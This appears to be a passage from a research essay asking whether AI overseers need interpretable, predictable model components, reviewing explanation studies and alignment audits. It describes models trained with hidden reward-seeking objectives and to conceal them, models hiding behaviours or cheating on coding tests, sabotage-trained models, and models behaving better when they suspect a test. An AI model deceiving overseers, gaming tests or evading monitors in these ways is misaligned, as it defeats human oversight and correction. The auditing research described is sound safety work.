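The red warning is an encouraging remedy, but it worked because the researchers already knew which apartments would fool the model. They suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases. That could work for cases that differ obviously from the training data, but an overseer would still have to catch mistakes on cases that look ordinary.

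### Predicting an AI's answer and deciding with its help

Researchers often use prediction tests to choose between types of explanation, assuming that the type that best helps people predict a model will also help them make decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) checked this assumption with photographs of 24 meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients, and was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers either by showing four meals it had classed as similar or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

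In the first experiment, the researchers told 183 people how much fat each meal contained and asked them to predict the AI's answer. In the second, 102 people made the judgement themselves, 65 of them with the AI's answer and explanations to help. The table shows how often people were right.

| Task | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Judging the meal when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
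| Judging the meal when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction test did not favor either type of explanation. But when the AI was wrong, people were right 15 percentage points more often if they saw similar meals than if they saw ingredient lists. With ingredient lists, they were right less than half the time. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same design and got the same main results.

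People's opinions were no better a guide. In the prediction task, 62% preferred the AI that showed similar meals. In the decision task, 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients, even though they were worse at overcoming its mistakes. The researchers suspect that the tasks demand different amounts of thought, because predicting the AI requires studying its explanation, while someone judging a meal can glance at the AI's answer and accept it.

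The prediction scores were also poor in absolute terms. Participants knew the true fat content, so they could have scored 75% by always predicting that the AI would be right. The explanations may have led them to expect mistakes in the wrong cases. When an explanation contained misidentified food or unsuitable examples, they predicted the AI's answer correctly only about 40% of the time.

Explanations improved decisions overall. People were right 74% of the time with the AI's answers and explanations, 68% with its answers alone and 46% with no AI, although the last two groups had fewer than 20 people each. So the results are evidence against using prediction tests to choose explanations, but not against giving people explanations in general.

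Both teams compared groups, and neither reports whether the individuals who predicted an AI best also caught the most mistakes. Different people did the two tasks in the meal experiments, so that study could not have answered that question. The answer would be useful to anyone choosing or training overseers, and finding it would only require giving the same people both tests.

### Explanations that hide a defect

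An explanation might at least reveal that a system has a serious fault. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) tested this with systems that answer questions about pictures. They secretly gave the systems some pictures in greyscale, while participants saw every picture in colour. They kept only pictures for which a system was right in colour and wrong in greyscale, so that losing colour caused every mistake. Eighty people saw only the answers, and another 80 also saw the systems' explanations. Both groups rated how well the AI could recognise colours, shapes and materials, and how competent it was overall.

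People rated the AI's ability to recognise colours higher when they saw the explanations, which should have made them more doubtful of it. For the greyscale pictures, average ratings were between 1.7 and 1.8 out of 5 without explanations and between 1.9 and 2.4 with them. Ratings of every other ability rose too.

The explanations may have been the problem. One system, when asked what season a greyscale picture showed, answered "fall" because "the trees are green and the grass is dry". It had no colour information, so "green" was presumably based on trees usually being green. A participant looking at the colour picture would see green trees and might conclude that the system could detect their colour.

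People were not completely fooled, since their ratings stayed low and, even without explanations, they rated colour recognition slightly below most other abilities. They also saw answers from several systems, with and without colour, in mixed order. A person who used one faulty system for a week might notice the pattern. Participants did not have to predict any answers, so the study shows only that explanations can hide a defect, not that people who can predict a system will miss its defects.

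*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports similar effects when language models are the readers. A simple model forecast a household's weekly electricity use, and language models wrote fluent explanations of each forecast from data about which inputs had influenced it. Language models then used the explanations in five tasks, such as judging how large the forecast's error was. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the tasks.

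In one task, the language models' average confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.95 out of 5 when they read the right explanation, and to 3.90 when they read one written for a different week. The increases are small, and the second narrowly missed statistical significance, but they hint that having any explanation can raise confidence. The effect of explanations was clearer when the researchers corrupted the forecasting model's inputs. The language models recognised 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable without explanations and only 15% with them. The explanations accurately described how the forecasting model had used the corrupted inputs, but did not mention that the inputs made no sense.

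The researchers suspect that fluent text would reassure people even more easily, but they did not test any. Hong and Roth's experiment with GPT-4 is better evidence about people, and it also found that confidence rose much more than accuracy. Chromik and colleagues found that explanations of a loan model made people think they understood it better than they did.

### Knowing the model and knowing where it errs

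Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, offer an explanation for results like these. They distinguish three things a person can know about a task: the right answer for each input, the model's answer for each input, and whether the model is wrong. If f(x) is the right answer for input x and g(x) is the model's answer, then

error(x) = 1 if f(x) ≠ g(x), and 0 otherwise

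A prediction test measures how well someone knows g. To catch a mistake, a person also needs to know something about f.

Under their assumptions, Chen and colleagues prove that an explanation based only on the model can help people predict its answers. But once people can see the model's answer, such an explanation can help them tell whether it is wrong only if they also have knowledge of the task. The proof assumes that the answer already makes the best use of the model's information about the right answer, so explaining how the model reached it adds no evidence about whether it is right.

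They illustrate this with an alien who cannot read any human language and has to check a model that sorts articles by topic. An explanation that highlights the word "basketball" can teach the alien that the model puts articles containing this string of symbols under sports. The alien could become very good at predicting the model without knowing whether basketball is a sport.

The people pricing apartments had an advantage over the alien because they knew something about homes. They could work out from the formula that a third bathroom would add $350,000, but to see that this was too much, they had to think about what it would really add to a one-bedroom apartment. The formula did not show them this, and it may have distracted them from thinking about it.

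Being able to predict a model is of limited use to an operator. A radiologist who can see the scan tool's answer does not need to predict it, but does have to decide whether to believe it. An explanation can still help by prompting the radiologist to use what they know. Chen and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. People may see that the model relies on something irrelevant, such as race when predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, or that it uses something relevant in the wrong way, such as treating more education as a sign that someone will reoffend.

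People's intuitions can also be wrong. In one collection of Chicago hotel reviews, those containing the word "Chicago" were more likely to be fake, because people inventing a review tended to name the city instead of giving details such as the street. Someone who saw that a model relied on this word might reject a correct answer.

In an experiment with 242 people, Chen and colleagues tested how much such intuitions matter. Participants guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from their age and education, with the help of a model's prediction and an explanation of which fact mattered more. When the researchers replaced the names of the facts with "feature A" and "feature B", people agreed with the model 71% of the time, compared with 54% when they knew what the facts were. People tend to accept an answer they cannot judge for themselves. However, the researchers made up the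 profiles and the predictions, and measured how often people agreed with the model, not whether they were right to. The experiment supports the idea that intuitions matter but does not test the theorem directly.

Knowing how a model behaves is more useful for finding mistakes before they happen. A developer who knows the right answers can use an explanation of the model to work out where it will be wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this when they designed their experiments. They saw that the formula put a high price on bathrooms, so they chose apartments with too many of them. They say this would have been harder with a hidden model. However, seeing the formula made participants worse at correcting the mistake.

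### Experts who inspect components

The studies of people in this section mostly tested members of the public, who spent minutes on simple tasks with little at stake. Their results could be too pessimistic about auditors who inspect a language model's components, because auditors have more time, can set their own tests, and are looking for faults instead of trying to get through a list of cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues accept that data scientists or specialists in a field might respond differently to a visible model.

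Other differences make the auditors' task harder. A formula with only two inputs made people overlook an absurd apartment, and an autoencoder's dictionary can contain thousands of features. Software could show an auditor only the few features that matter for a given answer, but the auditor would then depend on the software's choice. Auditors may also lack the knowledge of the task that Chen and colleagues consider essential. An interpretability researcher might know a lot about neural networks but little about medicine, and a language model answers questions in more fields than any one person knows well.

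Predicting what a component does is also a step further from catching a mistake than predicting the model's output. Even after an experiment has shown that the scan tool's "metal implants" feature lowers its estimate of bleeding, someone has to know enough medicine to recognise this as a mistake. A radiologist would see at once that the effect makes no sense, but might never look at the feature. The most promising use of component descriptions may therefore be to show suspicious features to subject experts, provided the descriptions include what the features do.

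The results for whole models give reason to doubt that an auditor who predicts components well will also catch the model's mistakes, but they cannot settle the question. Researchers could test this directly by giving specialists a model with planted faults, showing descriptions of its components to only some of the specialists, and counting the faults each group finds and the false alarms it raises.

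## Do overseers of language models need components they can predict?

The claim that nobody can oversee a model without being able to predict its components is most plausible for auditors, who may be looking for a fault that the model hides. But recent audits suggest that auditors can find many faults without knowing anything about components, and that descriptions of features seldom help them find the rest.

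### The case for the necessary form

An auditor who relies on a feature should be able to predict it, because a prediction can be checked, unlike a feeling of understanding. But this doesn't show that auditors must rely on features. Someone who looks only at a model's answers can also make claims that can be checked, such as that the model flatters users who mention their jobs.

People also need some expectation of how a component behaves before they can notice it misbehaving. If the imaginary scan tool's "metal implants" feature is active on a patient without implants, only someone who expected it to be inactive will see a warning sign. This need is hard to dispute for a single component, although software could supply the expectation by recording when each feature is usually active and flagging departures. A model can also go wrong while every component behaves as expected. For example,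 the "metal implants" feature hides bleeds on exactly the scans where people expect it to be active.

A more serious argument is that tests of outward behaviour are becoming less reliable, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that allow monitors to catch an AI system are weakening. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own investigations of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts from automated audits, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how far to discount the model's good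 results.

Models often don't mention that they suspect a test. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a pair of language models to look for suspicions that a model doesn't state. The first describes the tested model's internal activity at a given token in a few paragraphs, and the second tries to reconstruct that activity from the description. On 10 of 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions referred to a test in more than 5% of transcripts. On seven of those 10, Claude never said that it suspected a test.

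Auditors therefore have good reason to look inside models. But nobody in this study had to predict what a component would do. The researchers read descriptions of the model's whole internal state at one token, much as they would read a transcript. The argument supports access to a model's internals more than it supports the claim that overseers need components they can predict.

### A model with a hidden objective

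In the best-known test of auditors, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 the hidden aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Reward models rate a language model's answers during training.

According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the researchers planted this aim by first training the model on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, but others could hurt people, such as a dislike of advising users to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

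Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Their methods included examining sparse autoencoder features, searching the training data and tricking the model into revealing the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find the objective.

This doesn't show how much the features contributed, because the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single language-model agent later solved the same game in 13% of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The researchers considered interpretability tools and searches of the training data key to winning.

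Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report, however, that the features helped only if the autoencoder had been trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about the invented study. The agents failed when the autoencoder had been trained on other text. The features may therefore have been mainly a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. A real developer could do the same with its own training data, but a plain text search might be enough. Later agents that could search only the data from the earlier stage of training often typed in "reward model" and found the documents almost at once.

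Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with a different agent and an autoencoder trained only on general text. Feature descriptions didn't reliably improve the agent's success with any combination of other tools. They revealed individual habits, for example through a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not that the model knew these habits as errors that reward models make. An auditor could have predicted the chocolate feature perfectly and still missed the objective. The paragraph-long descriptions of whole internal states did lead agents to the objective, even when the agents had no access to training data. Those descriptions came from a copy of the audited model. It had already learned about the invented study, and further training apparently brought out this knowledge.

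### Audits with and without feature descriptions

One planted objective is a narrow test of a tool. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of a Meta language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any was right.

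The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58% of the time with the best tool. That tool used another language model to write many pieces of text for the audited model to continue outside the usual chat format, where the audited model was more likely to reveal hidden behavior. Feature descriptions helped little with any type of model.

Feature descriptions did help in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. For one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation and in 8 of 16 with feature descriptions. The descriptions included topics such as AI governance, which led the agent to ask about policy. But two tools that only varied the prompts each succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts.

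In another case, agents knew what a relevant feature responded to but still didn't know what fault to look for. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the tests. One feature responded to the input and output format of competitive programming problems, which was a useful clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for this kind of cheating.

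These results come close to refuting the claim that overseers need components they can predict. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents about it, the agent with the best tool found the behaviour more than 80% of the time without any information about components. However, the agent was an AI and had ten guesses, and the researchers warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally.

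Auditors succeeded much less often on the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and then from training that penalised confessions. The average success rate across tools was 22%, and no tool beat conversation alone by more than about two percentage points. Tools that examined or changed the models' internals did slightly worse than conversation on average. A defender of the necessary form could say that auditors must understand the components of such models and cannot do so yet. This is possible, but the experiment does not support it.

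Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied odd behaviours that models already had, rather than faults planted by researchers. In 26 of 30 attempts, for example, the model Gemma misstated the range of numbers that a short program could produce. When the researchers renamed the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. An agent had to predict, without seeing the outcome, whether such an edit would change the behaviour. It could read the transcript. In some conditions it could also look up the 15 most active features, with a description of each, at up to 32 tokens at a time.

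The feature descriptions didn't improve the agent's predictions, and neither did two other tools that put a model's internal activity into words. This held for both models under study and for predictors from three companies. The agents did use the tools' output, but missing or misleading clues offset the helpful ones. The output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, which the agent could already see, but almost never indicated that one caused the other.

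The agents could not run the edits or change activations, because that would have given them the answer. The experiment therefore shows only that reading descriptions adds little to reading a transcript, at least for fairly simple behaviours and with language models as the readers. Nobody has run the same test with people, who might use the descriptions better.

Developers still use features when they audit new models, often to check an idea they got from another source. In one test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of its internal state suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance. Researchers then traced the influence of individual features and found that one for numbers ending in 91 had more influence than one for numbers ending in 92.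 The features helped because the researchers knew both when they were active and how they affected the answer.

Karvonen and colleagues think such findings should count only as suggestive evidence about causes until someone confirms them by intervening. They also note that in most of their published case studies, developers don't report what a reader could have learned from the transcript alone. Without this comparison, no one can tell how much the tools added.

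### The objection to explaining models by their parts

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that this approach is a mistake. They describe language models as complex systems, whose behaviour arises from many weak connections and can't be explained by any small part. Meteorologists forecast the weather without following each molecule, and psychologists explain decisions without adding up the contributions of neurons. In their view, researchers should likewise study AI models at a higher level.

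They also point to the difference in size between a model and any explanation a person could use. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph, or about a kilobyte, which is around a billion times smaller. If an explanation that short captured everything the model does, that would suggest the model could be far simpler. An explanation of only the general pattern would leave out the rare cases where a model is most likely to be dangerous.

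This is a strong argument against explaining a whole model in a form that one person can grasp, but an audit can have a narrower aim. Someone who wants to know why Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to a message in English doesn't need to know how it writes poetry. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated this case using descriptions of the model's internal state, which suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. That led them to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. This is a fair counterexample to Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim a year earlier that the returns from interpretability were "roughly nonexistent". But the useful descriptions were of the model's whole state at a given token, which is closer to the higher-level approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend.

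The point about rare cases is harder to answer. The feature for words starting with S was inactive on "short", which is the kind of exception that a brief description omits, and an auditor can't ask about an exception they don't suspect.

Another reply is that researchers have chosen parts that are too small. A researcher commenting on the essay reported that 13 of 15 features in a small language model had almost no effect when removed one at a time, and that some groups of features that tended to be active together had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature. The comment gives few details, but the idea fits the earlier evidence that features act in combination. If the idea is right, overseers would need to predict groups of features and could ignore many individual features.

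Hendrycks and Hiscott favour looking beyond outward behaviour to find patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty. Overseers could then measure or change those patterns without being able to predict how any of the individual neurons will behave.

### Detectors built from internal activity

The simplest detector of this kind is a linear probe. Researchers collect examples with and without some property, such as requests with and without harmful intent, and record the model's internal activity on each. They fit a weight for each number in that activity. The weighted sum is the probe's score, and the probe raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The sum may contain thousands of numbers, and nobody has to describe any of them.

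Google DeepMind compared linear probes with sparse autoencoders and announced in March 2025 that it was giving autoencoder research a lower priority. Hendrycks and Hiscott recount that the autoencoders had done worse than a linear probe, a simple baseline, at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Features that people could describe were therefore less useful for this task than a probe that nobody had tried to understand.

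A defender might answer that a probe's score is itself a component, with the description "harmful intent", and that overseers must know when it will be high. It would indeed be reckless to rely on a probe without knowing how often it is wrong. But researchers can measure its misses and false alarms on labelled examples without anyone learning to predict its score on particular inputs. People similarly rely on smoke alarms because they know the alarms work, without having to predict exactly what will set them off.

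Probes have two drawbacks that descriptions might help with. A probe can learn the wrong property, such as rudeness instead of harmful intent, if the two occur together in the examples. It also detects only what somebody thought to look for. A list of described features could suggest a fault that nobody had considered, as it did for the model that was sceptical of AI regulation. Descriptions may therefore be more useful for deciding what to monitor than for monitoring it.

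### Models that report on themselves

Developers could also train a model to answer questions about itself. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did this with questions about a model's features and about interventions on its internal activity. In the intervention task, the researchers might give a model the text "Paris is the capital of" and replace part of its internal activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of". An explainer model then had to predict whether the answer would change and, if so, to what.

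After training, Qwen got both parts right 64% of the time when predicting its own answers, up from 5% without training. A similar-sized model from Meta got 54% after the same training on Qwen's answers. The researchers think a model has some advantage in explaining itself because the internal activity it has to explain is its own. However, Qwen was still right 60% of the time when it couldn't see the substituted activity, so it must have worked out most of its answers from the prompt and the training data. The results are therefore only modest evidence that Qwen could read its own internals.

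*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) applies the idea to misbehaviour. The researchers gave a newer Qwen model an "observer" that shares the model's weights but answers questions about the model's behaviour in the third person. They rewarded the observer when its answers matched what the model did, including answers about how the model's behaviour would change if the prompt changed.

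They then tested it on five types of problem that it had not trained on, including lying under pressure and cheating on programming tasks. The measure was the chance that a method gives a higher score to a random case of misbehaviour than to a random case without it, so guessing would score 0.5:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.91 |
| Training the model to be honest, then asking it | 0.86 |
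| A more capable model reading the transcript | 0.83 |
| A model trained to answer questions about internal activity | 0.80 |
| Asking the original model directly | 0.78 |

Two larger models trained on the same data scored only 0.68 and 0.65, so the observer probably benefited from sharing the model's weights. An overseer using the observer would ask questions in plain language without seeing any components.

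The overseer would still have to decide when to believe the observer's answers. The observer is part of the model it reports on, and its training rewarded accuracy only on questions whose answers the researchers could check. If a model had learned to hide something that nobody could check, the observer might hide it too. The cheating test also had only 40 examples. A good next step would be to test the observer on models with planted objectives like the one in Marks and colleagues' game.

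### Concepts without words

All these methods produce words or scores, but a model may use ideas that people have no words for. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such ideas in AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for directions that represented concepts. They kept the concepts that another program could learn from examples and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

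Four leading grandmasters tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's choices in similar positions and tried again with new positions. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying the examples, although nobody had explained the concepts in words. The study had only four players, and practice could account for some of the improvement.

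Choosing the move that AlphaZero would play is a form of forward simulation, so this study isn't evidence against requiring predictability. It suggests that experts can learn to predict a model's use of an idea that nobody can describe. A test that accepted only short written descriptions would wrongly classify such a component as beyond human understanding. However, the experts in this study were some of the best players in the world, and few overseers will have comparable expertise.

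### A stricter test

The experiment by Karvonen and colleagues is a good template for testing human overseers, because its questions have measured answers that the predictor can't look up. A test should also include unusual inputs and the effects of changing components, to cover more of the five abilities that oversight needs. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) already gives auditors interventions alongside descriptions and examples. Participants should state how confident they are, so that researchers can see whether they know the limits of their understanding. They should also look for a fault, because the purpose of predicting components is to help overseers find faults.

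A test of oversight should include some models that have no fault. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included such models in its test of Anthropic's auditing methods. A person working with an AI agent caught all three models that had learned to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did, so a harder test should use models that are.

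In such a study, sixty auditors could each spend four hours on each of eight models, six with a fault and two without (these numbers are invented). They would get feature descriptions covering both causes and effects for half of the models, and could only question the other half. Each model would appear equally often in both conditions. Some faults should be planted and others should arise naturally, because tools that helped with planted faults in earlier audits did not help with the natural behaviours that Karvonen and colleagues studied.

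Before looking for faults in a model with descriptions, the auditors answer 40 questions about it. Twenty ask whether a feature will be active, half of them on kinds of text that were not among the examples. The other twenty ask whether switching a feature off will change the model's answer. Auditors give a probability each time, and the researchers calculate the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

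Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. An auditor who is sure of a wrong answer therefore scores much worse than one who admits to not knowing.

If auditors find 35% of faults without descriptions and 50% with them, and one auditor's results on different models correlate at 0.2, the study would have about a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The study would take 1,920 hours of skilled work, which is expensive but affordable for a large AI company.

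A difference of this size would show that descriptions help, but not that they are necessary. To test whether they are necessary, the researchers could look for auditors who find all three faults without descriptions and raise no alarm about the sound model. If every auditor had the same 35% chance of finding each fault, only two or three of the 60 would find all three by luck. If 15 did, some of them would probably be counterexamples to the necessary form, and the researchers could check by giving them new models to audit.

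The researchers could also check whether auditors with better Brier scores find more faults, though a correlation might only mean that able people do well at both. To test this, they could give another group of auditors descriptions with some attached to the wrong features. If that group predicted badly but found just as many faults, the descriptions would be helping in some way other than by making components predictable, perhaps by suggesting questions to ask.
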